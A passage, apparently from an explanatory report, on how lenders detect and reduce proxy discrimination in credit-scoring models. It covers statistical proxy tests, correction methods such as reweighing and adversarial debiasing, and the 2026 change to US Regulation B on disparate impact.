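Sharma compared the test with older measures on synthetic data in which 20% of people belonged to the group. The first feature was a smooth ramp, with the group's share rising steadily with the feature's value. The second had a local pocket, with the group concentrated in a narrow band in the middle of the range. The third was a yes/no feature that was rarely "yes". The table gives average results for proxies of strength 40.

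| Feature | Largest share | Correlation | Mutual information | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth ramp | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.263 | 0.94 |
| Local pocket | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.126 | 0.52 |
| Rare value | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.012 | 0.51 |

The largest share exceeds the threshold of 0.826 for all three features. AUC stays close to 0.5 for the local pocket and the rare value, although both contain strong evidence of group membership. At strength 19, the level that the threshold represents, the largest share averaged only 0.81, 0.78 and 0.74 for the three features, so the test would typically miss proxies of that strength. The shortfall is probably due in large part to the cautious estimates.

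The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older measures. For the pocket, Sharma calculated AUC by ranking people on the feature's raw value, which can't reveal a concentration in the middle. A classifier that learned where the pocket was would have an AUC of about 0.72. Mutual information also detected the pocket, with a score about half that of the ramp. The test's advantage is clearest for rare values, where even a trained classifier would have an AUC of only about 0.52.

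On the census data, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for men, "wife" and work in private households as proxies for women, and birth in Haiti or Jamaica as a proxy for Black people. It flagged nothing for white people, who made up 85.5% of the sample, because the threshold for a group that large is 0.991. A lender can see from these results which values to examine, but could not from a single correlation for "country of birth".

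Upstart, Sharma's employer, funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. It would benefit if regulators accepted this kind of test, which makes independent trials on real credit data more important. Sharma used only synthetic and public data. (The same paper proposes a way to adjust the features that the test flags.)

A bigger limitation, which Sharma acknowledges, is that the test addresses only simple proxies. In the earlier example of a hundred 60/40 features, each feature has an evidence strength of 1.5. A lender that flagged only features with a strength of at least 19, or even 3, would pass all of them, although together they identify the group almost perfectly.

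### Guessing the group from all the features

A joint audit tests all the features together to find complex proxies. The lender takes applicants whose group it knows and trains a classifier to predict the group from all the credit model's inputs. The lender then measures the classifier's AUC on other applicants. Navya and colleagues ran this kind of audit to test for gender in Taiwanese card records.

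The classifier should be at least as flexible as the credit model. A logistic regression could miss an interaction like the one between age and school attendance, while a credit model built from decision trees might find it. If the race labels are imputed with BISG and the features include an applicant's address, the classifier will partly learn to reproduce BISG, and its score will overstate how well the features predict race.

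An AUC near 0.5 is fairly reassuring if the classifier is strong and the labels are accurate, because a model can't use information that its inputs don't contain. But it doesn't rule out a rare but revealing value such as Ruth's club dues. A high AUC shows only that the information is available to the credit model. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) observe in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* that almost any protected trait becomes predictable once a model has enough inputs. A rule against high AUCs would therefore ban most machine-learning models.

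They illustrate the difference with a bank that lends by ZIP code in a town with four equally large ZIP codes, two with only white residents and two with only Black residents. The bank lends in one white area and one Black area. ZIP code predicts race perfectly, so a joint audit of the bank's data has an AUC of 1. But the bank approves the same share of each group, and its rule doesn't distinguish Black areas from white ones.

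Equal approval rates can also hide a proxy. Suppose another bank approves people in the white areas who are keen to borrow, and people in the Black areas who are not. If half of each group is keen, the approval rates are equal. But the bank has used ZIP code to separate Black applicants from white ones, and it offers loans to the Black applicants least likely to accept them. Datta and colleagues call this masked proxy use, and they argue that an auditor has to look inside the model to find it.

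### Finding a proxy inside the model

Datta and colleagues define "proxy use" as a model's use of a component that both predicts the protected trait and influences the decision. A component is any intermediate calculation, such as one branch of a decision tree. Their software breaks the model into components and measures how strongly each one predicts the trait and how much it influences the decision.

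The first number is the component's association with the group:

association = mutual information between the component and the group / their joint uncertainty

The measure is 1 if each variable reveals the other perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Ruth's old phone scores about 0.06. A full ZIP code isn't a perfect proxy for race because the measure works in both directions, and knowing people's race doesn't reveal their ZIP code. But the question "Is this one of the white ZIP codes?" is a perfect proxy in the four-area town. Unlike the harmless bank's rule, the masked bank's rule contains that question.

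The second number, influence, is how often the decision would change if the component's output for one applicant were replaced with its output for another applicant chosen at random. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with high debts and also refuses anyone else who receives a pension. If a fifth of applicants receive a pension, there is a 32% chance that one of two random applicants receives one and the other doesn't (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). This difference changes the decision only for people with low debts. If half of pensioners and half of non-pensioners have low debts, the influence of the pension question is 16%.

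The software reports components for which both numbers exceed limits the auditor sets. People then decide whether each use is acceptable. In a test on Japanese credit data, the researchers deleted gender and trained a decision tree. The tree's decisions had an association with gender of only 0.005, but its first question, whether the applicant was jobless, had an association of 0.020. The researchers thought a lender might justify that question as relevant to repayment. Both associations are weak and the data cover only 125 people, so the example is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence of a problem with the model.

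Datta and colleagues proved that no definition of proxy use based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements, including that a model doesn't use a proxy if its inputs are unrelated to the group. They therefore based their definition on the model's code, so two models that make identical decisions can get different results. A lender could hide a proxy by rewriting its model. Their test also needs full access to the model, and it can miss many weak proxies scattered through different parts of it.

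Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson adapted the idea to linear models in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, published in 2018. A linear model's score is a weighted sum, β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ..., and they treat any part of that sum as a possible proxy:

component = α₁β₁x₁ + α₂β₂x₂ + ..., with every α between 0 and 1

An α of 0 leaves a feature out, and an α of 1 includes its whole contribution. The association is the squared correlation between the component and the group. The influence is the component's variance divided by the variance of the whole score.

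This version can find a complex proxy made of many weak features. In the example with a hundred 60/40 features, a component that uses one feature has an association of 0.04, while a component that uses all of them with equal weights has an association of 0.81. A hundred features have more than 10³⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one, but Yeom and colleagues turned the search into an optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently.

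Neither version shows why a component predicts default. Both could flag the prepaid phone contract from the earlier example whether or not it had any effect of its own on default. To find out, the lender would have to refit the model with the group label included, much as Berg and colleagues did with customers' ages.

### Testing embeddings

Embeddings are harder to test because their individual numbers, of which a text embedding can have thousands, rarely mean anything by themselves. Rotating the whole embedding would lose no information, but it would change every coordinate and could change the result of a single-feature test on each one. For language models, Sharma suggests instead using a classifier to estimate the writer's group from the whole text, so that messages that reveal the group can be adjusted before they reach the model. Sharma has not tested this idea.

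A joint audit works on embeddings, and researchers already do something similar when they train probes on them. But the results are often so alike that a lender would learn little about its own model from another high score. Probes identify a speaker's sex from voice embeddings almost perfectly, for example. The auditor also needs data on enough people. If each of 5,000 people were assigned 4,000 random numbers, an ordinary linear fit to those numbers would appear to explain about 80% of the variation in group membership, even though they contain no information about it. The lender would discover the mistake only by testing the fit on people whose data was not used to make it.

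Tests for proxy use are even less suited to embeddings. Datta and colleagues note that a deep neural network would become a prohibitively large program if written in a form their software can search. Yeom and colleagues' method could examine a linear credit model that takes an embedding as input, but not the network that produced the embedding. The method's results would also depend on the arbitrary arrangement of the embedding's coordinates.

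The closest equivalent for a large network is to change its internal activity and see whether its decisions change. Amplifying a demographic signal, as Tripathy and Buckmann did, can show what a model could do but not what it normally does. Neutralising the signal, as Karvonen and Marks did in their hiring experiments, is a better test of normal use. In lending, though, the same signal might also carry information about income or debt, and removing it could change decisions for that reason. A lender could check this by comparing applicants with similar finances, but it would need to know their actual groups, and for race it usually has only BISG estimates.

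## How can a credit model be made to rely less on proxies?

A lender can make a credit model rely less on proxies by changing the model's inputs, how its feature weights are estimated, or its training objective. The lender can also change the decisions it bases on the scores. In published tests, most of these methods reduced accuracy only slightly. But nearly all of them need group labels (known or imputed membership of a protected group) for past borrowers, and methods that aim only to close gaps between groups can make a model rely more on proxies.

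| Method | What it changes | Group labels for past borrowers? | Group labels for new applicants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping or capping a feature | Inputs | Only to choose the feature | No |
| Feature adjuster | Inputs | Yes | No |
| Fitting with the group included | Weights | Yes | No |
| Reweighing | Training data | Yes | No |
| Adversarial debiasing | Training goal | Yes | No |
| Separate cut-offs | Decisions | To choose the cut-offs | Yes |
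| Search for less discriminatory alternatives | Choice of model | To compare the models | No |

### Dropping or capping a feature

Lenders usually drop a feature once they identify it as a proxy, which also discards any information it held about repayment. Lam (2024), in *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference*, tested this approach on a US government survey of mortgage borrowers by removing every feature whose correlation with being Black was stronger than 0.05 in either direction. Removing these 89 of the 1,012 features made the model significantly less accurate at predicting default. The remaining 923 features could still have acted as a proxy in combination.

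Removing every feature correlated with a protected attribute is rarely possible. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, quote a research director at Philadelphia's probation department: "If you wanted to remove everything correlated with race, you couldn't use anything." *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* instead identifies the features responsible for a model's unequal treatment of groups, then uses them to balance fairness against accuracy.

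A lender can also keep a feature but cap its value. Sharma gives the example of length of credit history, which can be a proxy for age. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 200 of them are over 62. Fifty applicants have histories longer than 40 years, and 48 of those are over 62. Another 350 have histories of 15 to 40 years, including 102 people over 62. If the lender records every history longer than 15 years as 15, all 400 applicants share one value, and 38% of them are over 62. The feature still separates long histories from short ones, but the credit model can no longer use it to single out the oldest applicants.

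### Correcting a proxy with the other features

Sharma proposes a more general version of capping, called a feature adjuster. It works as follows:

1. The lender identifies a proxy with the distributional test described earlier.
2. It trains a separate model, g, that takes an applicant's other features and produces a correction, which may be positive or negative.
3. It adds the correction to the proxy, so the adjusted value is x + g(other features).
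4. It gives the credit model the adjusted value instead of the original.

Training the adjuster means minimising

M² + λ × average squared correction

where M is a smooth approximation of the group's largest share in any region of the adjusted feature. The weight λ limits how far the adjuster moves people's values. Computing M requires group labels for past borrowers, but the finished adjuster doesn't need a new applicant's label.

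Suppose an applicant has a 42-year credit history, and her old phone and her email provider each make it more likely that she is over 62. The adjuster might subtract 20 years, leaving 22. It might subtract nothing for an applicant with a 22-year history and neither clue, so both applicants would have the same adjusted value.

Sharma tested the method on synthetic data with 20 other features, two of which together revealed the group. With λ at 0.05, the adjusted feature's largest group share was 35% to 72% lower than the original's, and every feature that had failed the proxy test now passed it. When the proxies were strongly predictive, keeping them unchanged raised the credit model's AUC by 0.042 to 0.051 compared with dropping them. The adjusted versions retained 68% to 88% of that gain with a neural network as the adjuster, and 79% to 90% with boosted trees. For weakly predictive proxies,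 the gain was only 0.003 to 0.012, so the retained share, which ranged from 39% to 137%, is mostly noise.

A second test used 2018 census data from California to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Education was the proxy because its lowest levels were a clue that someone belonged to the census category "some other race alone". The table shows results for the neural-network adjuster.

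| Version of the education feature | Group's largest share | AUC gain over dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.294 | 0.0102 |
| Random noise added | 0.256 | 0.0011 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.2 | 0.240 | 0.0091 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.05 | 0.161 | 0.0079 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.001 | 0.140 | 0.0052 |
| Dropped | 0.114 | 0 |

The adjuster reduced the clue with much smaller trade-offs than random noise did. But education was a weak proxy here. About 70% of people without a high-school diploma did not belong to the group, and education counted as a proxy only because Sharma lowered the required strength of evidence from 19 to 3. The test also concerned income, not repayment.

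A more serious weakness is that the adjuster doesn't reduce how much the features together reveal about the group. In the credit-history example, the credit model also receives the applicant's phone and email provider, so it can learn that an adjusted value of 22 means 42 years for someone with both clues and 22 years for someone with neither. Because the correction depends only on features the credit model already has, a flexible enough model can undo it exactly. An ideal joint audit would therefore give the same AUC for the adjusted and original data.

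A simpler credit model might not learn to undo the corrections to its features, in which case it would rely less on the proxy. But it might also be less accurate, because some of the accuracy that adjusted features retain may come from undoing the corrections. Sharma recommends checking for unequal outcomes as well.

### Fitting the model with the group included

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, keep the contentious features but correct their weights. Their method has two steps:

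1. Fit the model to past borrowers with group membership z included: y = α + βx + γz + ε.
2. Score every applicant with their own x but the same value of z, usually the average z̄: ŷ = α + βx + γz̄.

Including z in the first step prevents omitted-variable bias, in which x absorbs the group's effect. Giving everyone the same z in the second step keeps group membership from directly affecting anyone's score.

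The prepaid phone contract in the earlier example had no effect of its own on default, but a model without group labels gave it a weight of 6 percentage points. With or without the contract, 20% of group A and 10% of group B default, so adding z to the model reduces the contract's weight to zero. With z then set to 0.5 for everyone, the model predicts a default rate of 10% + 0 × x + 10% × 0.5, or 15%, for each applicant.

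The AUC falls from 0.56 to 0.50, because all the accuracy that the contract had added came from revealing the group.

If the contract had added 4 points to default risk in both groups, the model without group labels would have given it a weight of 10 points and the corrected model a weight of 4. Members of A have prepaid contracts more often, so their average prediction would still have been higher than B's, but by 2.4 points instead of 6. The method removes the proxy effect without forcing the groups to have equal average predictions.

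The method works less well with imputed group labels. In the original example, where the contract has no effect, if the lender assigned one borrower in ten to the wrong group at random, least squares would still give the contract a weight of 2.8 points, so nearly half the proxy effect would remain.

Yang and Dobbie tested the correction on 264,379 criminal defendants in New York City, predicting who would fail to appear in court. They compared it with a model that left out race, assuming that judges would release the half of defendants with the lowest predicted risk under each model. The correction raised the Black share of those released from 69.5% to 70.4%, while the rate of missed court dates rose only from 8.38% to 8.40%.

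The correction reduced accuracy only slightly, partly because there was little proxy effect to remove. Being ten years older lowered the predicted risk by 2.8 points in the model without race and 2.6 points in the corrected one. Phone records or social-media posts might reveal more about race than these defendants' ages and criminal records did, and correcting for that could reduce accuracy more.

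Yang and Dobbie also fitted the model to white defendants only and applied it to everyone, reasoning that past discrimination might have distorted white people's records less. With 90% of defendants released, the rate of missed court dates was 12.90%, compared with 12.61% under the model that left out race. In lending, this approach could misjudge a feature that means something different for another group, such as a short mortgage history among people who mostly rent.

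### Why flexible models are harder to correct

Pope and Sydnor's method depends on a reliable estimate of the group's effect. Gillis found that lasso, a kind of regression that discards less useful features, kept race when trained on some random samples of the data and discarded it when trained on others. The correction would then depend partly on chance.

Alternative data could make this worse. If hundreds of features together identify the group almost perfectly, the label adds little new information. The algorithm could then spread the group's effect over those features and put almost no weight on the label, so giving everyone the same label would correct very little.

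Yang and Dobbie suggest removing each feature's link with race before training. For the prepaid contract feature, a lender could subtract the average for the applicant's group (0.8 for A and 0.2 for B) from the applicant's value.

| | With a prepaid contract | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 |
| Group B | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 |

Both groups now average zero, so a straight line fitted to the new feature can't pick up the difference between them. But each of the four values occurs in only one group, so a decision tree could identify everyone's group perfectly, which makes the feature a far better proxy than it was before. The lender would also need to know each new applicant's group to do the subtraction. Yang and Dobbie acknowledge that machine-learning models need more work.

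### Scoring everyone as White

Lam gives a causal argument for a similar method. A person's ZIP code may affect their creditworthiness directly, for example through the local job market, and a lender could legitimately use that. But ZIP code and creditworthiness may also be correlated because race influences both. The method aims to keep the direct effect and block the link through race:

1. Keep only features that plausibly affect creditworthiness. Exclude features such as names, hair length and musical taste, which may predict default only through their link with race.
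2. Check that every value of each feature occurs in every racial group. If almost no white borrowers attended historically Black colleges, the model can't separate the effect of attending one from the effect of race, so remove or replace that value.
3. Train the model with race included.
4. Score every applicant as White.

In the mortgage test, this model recovered most of the accuracy the lender would lose by dropping the 89 features. It was only slightly less accurate than a model that used applicants' actual race. However, the comparison mainly shows the value of keeping the 89 features, because a model that kept them and left out race might have done about as well. The test did not measure whether race still affected the scores through other features. Lam also used boosted trees, which may not attribute the full effect of race to the race label.

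This approach requires strong causal assumptions. The first step relies on judgement about what affects creditworthiness, and would exclude many Facebook likes, since liking a band expresses musical taste. Family wealth could affect both where people live and whether they repay, so the weight on ZIP code might not be a purely causal effect. Lam accepts that such influences may exist but argues that controlling for protected characteristics is enough to prevent proxy discrimination.

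The overlap check is also harder to pass with many features. In the earlier example of a hundred 60/40 features, every value is common in both groups, but most combinations of values occur almost entirely in one group. The model would have few or no comparable people in the other group to learn from.

Scoring everyone as White can also make predicted risks too low or too high overall. In the prepaid example, scoring everyone as a member of group B gives a predicted default rate of 10%, but 15% of borrowers default. The lender would have to recalibrate the model before using it to set interest rates.

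### Changing the training data or the training goal

Reweighing makes some past borrowers count more than others during training, so that default is no longer correlated with group membership. Each borrower's weight is

(group's share of borrowers × outcome's share of borrowers) / share of borrowers with both

The table applies this to the 200 borrowers in the prepaid example.

| | Borrowers | Weight | Weighted total |
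|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, defaulted | 20 | 0.75 | 15 |
| Group A, repaid | 80 | 1.06 | 85 |
| Group B, defaulted | 10 | 1.50 | 15 |
| Group B, repaid | 90 | 0.94 | 85 |

The default rate is now 15% in both groups, and it is also 15% among people with and without prepaid contracts. A model trained on the weighted data therefore does not use the contract to predict default.

But reweighing can also change the weight on features that are not proxies. In the earlier debt example, default depended only on debt, and group B had more people with high debt. Reweighing would lower the predicted risk for high debt from the correct 12% to 11.2%, and raise it for medium debt from 4% to 4.7%. Pope and Sydnor's method, with a separate weight for each level of debt, would leave the predictions unchanged.

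Adversarial debiasing instead changes the model's training objective. As in the version described earlier for embeddings, the model trains against an adversary, which in credit scoring is typically trained to predict the group from the model's risk estimate. Upstart's *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* states that the lender uses this method and that it improves fairness significantly with minimal loss of accuracy, though this is the company's assessment of its own product.

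Both methods can narrow a gap by using proxies to favor the group that had worse scores. Suppose a lender trains its model to approve pensioners and younger applicants at equal rates, without giving it anyone's age. Pensioners have lower incomes, so they start with worse scores. Because pensioners own old phones more often, the model can use the phone as a proxy for age and narrow the gap by raising the scores of applicants with old phones. Ruth would benefit, and so would a 30-year-old with an old phone, but a pensioner with a new phone would not.

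### Adjusting the cut-offs

A lender can keep the model unchanged and set a different cut-off for each group. Suppose it approves everyone with a predicted risk below 20%, and this includes 50% of group A and 75% of group B. Its adverse impact ratio, one group's approval rate divided by that of the most favoured group, is 0.50/0.75, or 0.67. If raising A's cut-off to 24% increases A's approval rate to 60%, the ratio rises to 0.80. The model's AUC stays the same because the scores haven't changed, but the lender takes on riskier borrowers.

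Reject-option adjustment changes only the decisions close to the cut-off. If the lender applied it to predicted risks between 16% and 24%, it would approve pensioners and refuse younger applicants in that range. Ruth, whose predicted risk rose to 23% because of her old phone, would get her loan, but a younger applicant at 18% would no longer get his.

Yang and Dobbie describe a proposal by Kleinberg and colleagues to give a model full use of race and then choose cut-offs that produce the desired mix of people. The most accurate ranking within each group gives the best results for any given mix. But the proposal uses race to decide each applicant's case, and Yang and Dobbie doubt that this is legal. It also doesn't make the model rely less on proxies.

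### A comparison on 20,000 loan applications

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared several of these methods on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. About 15% of the loans defaulted within a year. The models did not use sensitive attributes, but their scores still disadvantaged a "marginalized ethno-socioeconomic subgroup."

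| Model | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With reweighing | 0.011 lower than without it | 0.85 |
| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

The neural network was more accurate than logistic regression but had a wider gap. Adversarial debiasing narrowed the gap substantially, and the debiased model was still more accurate than the ordinary logistic regression. Alcarva concludes that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people assume.

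This is useful evidence from real loan applications, but it comes from one lender. The subgroup combines ethnicity with socio-economic position, so part of the original gap may reflect income differences that a lender could legitimately consider. The ratio also depends on how many people the lender approves. The same model could give a ratio of 0.89 when the lender approves 80% of one group and 90% of another, but 0.67 when it approves 40% and 60%. Reweighing and adversarial debiasing can both raise the ratio by using proxies to compensate, so a higher ratio is not evidence that a model uses fewer proxies.

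### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Lenders can also build many models and choose one that predicts about as well as the original with smaller gaps between groups. *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence (2019)* describes such a search for credit models:

1. Build a baseline model without protected characteristics and measure the gaps in its results.
2. Check that every feature has a valid business justification.
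3. Build alternatives. With traditional models, this means adding, dropping or swapping features, such as one type of credit score for another. Machine-learning models can be adjusted in many more ways.
4. Choose an alternative that is similarly predictive but less discriminatory.

Measuring the gaps between groups requires group labels, but the model doesn't need them as inputs. If the lender tries hundreds of models on the same applicants, the one with the smallest gap will rank first partly by chance. Testing that model on new applicants would show how much of the improvement is real.

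The search also requires deciding how much accuracy to give up. Suppose the baseline has an AUC of 0.750 and an adverse impact ratio of 0.70, and an alternative has an AUC of 0.745 and a ratio of 0.82. *Algorithmic UDAP (2025)* reports that courts and regulators have variously asked for alternatives that are "equally effective", "approximately equally effective" or able to "serve the same purpose". This alternative might fail the strictest standard but pass the others. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms (2024)*, courts have accepted that an alternative may involve some administrative costs.

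There is also disagreement about what the search should minimise. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* proposes choosing, among equally accurate models, the one with the weakest total proxy power. Minimising the gap in approvals could lead to a different choice. For example, a model that rewards old phones to help pensioners might have the smallest gap, while a model that ignores phones would rely less on a proxy.

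### Is training on protected data itself unequal treatment?

Critics object that a lender that uses race to build a model is discriminating, whatever the purpose. Prince and Schwarcz list methods like Pope and Sydnor's as possible remedies for proxy discrimination, but acknowledge that such methods explicitly discriminate by group to prevent the effects of discrimination. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, warn that American courts are likely to treat race-aware fairness methods as "algorithmic affirmative action" and may forbid them.

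Yang and Dobbie reply that a model without race labels still uses race through proxies. Pope and Sydnor's method uses race labels only to remove that influence. It gives the same prediction to two applicants who differ only in race, but so does a model that leaves out race, so this property is not by itself a reason to prefer their method.

The stronger argument is about the weights. In the prepaid example, the model without group labels estimates the risk of a group B member with a prepaid contract at 18% instead of 10%, because prepaid contracts are common in group A. Pope and Sydnor's correction removes this penalty without using her group to score her.

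How much a model implicitly uses race has to be measured. The New York weights changed only slightly when race was included, but a lender needs group labels to find out whether the same is true of its own model. This is a good reason to let lenders use such labels at least for testing, even if they are not allowed to train the final model on them.

The reply is weaker as a defence of reweighing and adversarial debiasing. These methods don't use a new applicant's group either, but they aim to make groups' results more alike, and they can change the weight on a variable such as debt even when it isn't acting as a proxy. The reply fails for separate cut-offs, which can give two applicants with the same predicted risk different decisions solely because they belong to different groups.

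## When does using a proxy break discrimination law?

In the United States, a lender breaks federal credit law if it uses a proxy to favour or disfavour a protected group. Since 21 July 2026, the main federal credit regulation has not covered proxies that harm a group unintentionally. The Fair Housing Act, some state laws and European law can still apply in such cases.

### What changed in July 2026

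The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans credit discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex, age and several other traits. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the detailed rules in Regulation B and publishes official comments on how to read them. From 1977, Regulation B stated that Congress had meant an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, to apply to credit.

The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), replaced the earlier sentence on the effects test with a statement that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". It also rewrote comment 6(a)-2, so that neutral criteria are now illegal only if they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics.

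If Ruth's lender added the phone feature only to improve accuracy, it no longer has to justify the feature under Regulation B, no matter how many more pensioners it refuses as a result.

Regulation B treats age differently from the other protected traits. A statistically sound scoring system may use age directly, as long as it doesn't penalise applicants for being 62 or over, and it may favour them. A lender could therefore raise the scores of people with old phones to help older applicants. Using a proxy for race to help applicants of a particular race would fit the new ban on "advantaging".

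No protected trait except age may be a variable in a scoring system. This older restriction may conflict with Pope and Sydnor's correction, which uses race to fit the model. A lender could argue that the finished score complies because race isn't a variable in it, but the comment doesn't settle the point.

### Does the Act itself cover unintended effects?

The Bureau's main argument is about the credit law's wording. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions and covering it fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and a policy can make homes unavailable without anyone intending it. The credit law has no such phrase. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, had relied only on congressional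 committee reports.

Opponents reply that the phrase "on the basis of" is enough to cover disparate impact. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the Supreme Court used those words in *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it expanded the credit law in 1976, and has since amended the law without excluding disparate impact.

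The Fair Housing Act's section on home loans is harder for the Bureau to reconcile with its position. That section bans discrimination "because of" race and, like the credit law, has no wording about effects, yet the Supreme Court held that it covers disparate impact. The Bureau answers that the same section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, such as local schools. That exemption would be pointless if the section banned only intentional discrimination. The credit law's exceptions mostly let lenders ask about or use a protected trait in limited circumstances, so they make sense even if the law covers only intentional discrimination. This difference is real, but the two lending bans are otherwise so similar that a court could rule either way.

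Courts don't have to accept the Bureau's reading, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told them to stop deferring to agencies on unclear statutes. Courts also have little precedent to follow. By the Bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under the credit law with little analysis, and two others have assumed without deciding that such claims are possible.

The Bureau also argued that disparate-impact liability discourages new models that could expand credit and pushes lenders to balance outcomes by race, which might violate the Constitution. Opponents answered that the Bureau had given no examples of lenders doing this. They added that lending to one person, unlike admitting one to a university, doesn't have to mean turning another away. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, but the Bureau adopted it unchanged.

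Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) brought the first in Washington, DC, in May 2026, but did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. According to NCLC's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second on 29 October in federal court in Massachusetts. They also challenge new limits on claims that lenders discouraged people from applying, and on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. NCLC represents the plaintiffs, so its account of the rule is not neutral.

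Neither court appears to have ruled by early December 2026. A successful suit might not help everyone refused a loan in the meantime, because the Act protects lenders that follow an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes down the regulation.

### Three ways a lender can end up using a proxy

| What happened | Position under Regulation B | How settled is it? |
|---|---|---|
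| The lender chose a feature because it tracks race | Illegal | Settled, but intent can be hard to prove |
| The model found a proxy unprompted | Not covered | Settled for the regulation, arguable under the Act |
| An audit revealed the leakage and the lender kept the feature | Depends on why the lender kept it | Arguable |

In the first case, suppose a lender adds the prepaid phone contract to its model because it knows that most people with one belong to group A. The lender can't defend itself by saying it only wanted to reduce defaults, because disparate treatment doesn't require ill will. An email explaining the choice would be strong evidence of intent. Without one, a court might infer intent from how closely the feature tracks the group. The Supreme Court observed in a 1993 case that "A tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews." Intent is harder to infer from a complex proxy, because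 it can combine features that each reveal little about group membership.

In the second case, the lender trains a model without race, and the model weights the prepaid contract only because it is linked to group A. This is lawful under Regulation B because no one designed or applied the feature with the required intent.

Several commenters had warned the CFPB about automated models, where intent is especially hard to prove. The CFPB replied that deliberate proxies would remain illegal. It wrote that if other neutral policies with unequal effects escape liability, that is "a choice of Congress". An applicant could still sue and ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading of the Act.

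In the third and hardest case, a lender learns from an audit that the prepaid contract feature is acting as a demographic proxy, but keeps using it. The lender's best precedent is *Feeney*, a 1979 Supreme Court case about a Massachusetts law that gave military veterans preference for state jobs. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, and the legislature almost certainly knew that most of them were. The Court upheld the law because discriminatory purpose requires more than awareness of the consequences. A decision-maker must act at least partly because of the harm to the group, not merely in spite of it. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but lenders would surely cite it in a credit case.

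The applicant could point to the word "applied" in the new comment, because a lender that adopted a feature innocently can still go on applying it for a bad reason. She could also cite the Bureau's discussion of punitive damages. Under the Act, courts setting these damages must consider how far a violation was intentional, which opponents took as a sign that some violations are unintentional. The Bureau replied that the provision might only distinguish degrees of intent, such as "purposeful" and "knowing", and that even reckless disregard for the law counts as intentional behaviour. That reply helps the applicant only a little, because knowing that a feature has unequal effects is different from knowingly breaking the law.

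The outcome would probably depend on the audit's findings. If adding group labels to the model reduces the contract's weight to zero, the lender would struggle to give a neutral reason for keeping the contract in the model, but would have a better explanation if some weight remained. Rejecting an equally accurate model with less leakage would also look suspicious, although Regulation B no longer requires the lender to adopt one.

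### Can lenders still test for proxies?

Some lenders worried that the rule would make their own testing risky. They asked the Bureau to confirm that they could still use proxy analysis, such as estimating race from surnames and addresses, to check the make-up of their applicants. The Bureau declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be "too nuanced and detailed" for a regulation. It added that it had neither the authority nor the expertise to explain how to comply with other laws. The rule doesn't ban such tests, but it gives lenders no explicit assurance that they are allowed.

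This uncertainty matters most when a lender audits its model, because the audit creates a record that an applicant might use in court. A lender that never tests can say it didn't know about a proxy. Regulation B makes some self-tests privileged, but the privilege generally doesn't cover statistical analysis of existing loan files, which most of the proxy tests described earlier rely on.

Acting on the results also carries some risk. The Bureau argued on constitutional grounds that lenders trying to avoid unequal outcomes may end up making decisions because of race. That concern applies much more clearly to setting separate cut-offs for each group than to dropping a feature for everyone.

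### The Fair Housing Act

The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in home lending. Industry lawyers who welcomed the change to Regulation B expect it to matter most for credit cards, car finance, unsecured personal loans and some business credit (Consumer Finance Monitor blog, 2026). Many lenders that use phone or social-media data offer these kinds of loans.

But the Fair Housing Act can cover an unsecured loan. NCLC notes that the Act applies to loans to improve or maintain a home, which would probably include Ruth's $2,000 for a boiler. If the phone feature led the lender to refuse more women than men, even unintentionally, she might have a claim based on sex. She could not bring one based on age, because the Act covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, disability and having children in the household, but not age or marital status.

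HUD (2026), the US housing department, also proposed in January to remove its own disparate-impact regulations, but it does not appear to have issued a final rule by late November. Removing them would not overturn *Inclusive Communities*. Lehman (2026), in *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, explains that courts would no longer have HUD's test for who must prove what and would have to decide for themselves when a claim succeeds.

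According to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), HUD now prioritises cases of intentional discrimination. In December 2025, the Justice Department also removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers federally funded programmes. Private plaintiffs and states will therefore probably have to bring more of the cases about unintended effects.

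### New Jersey, Massachusetts and other states

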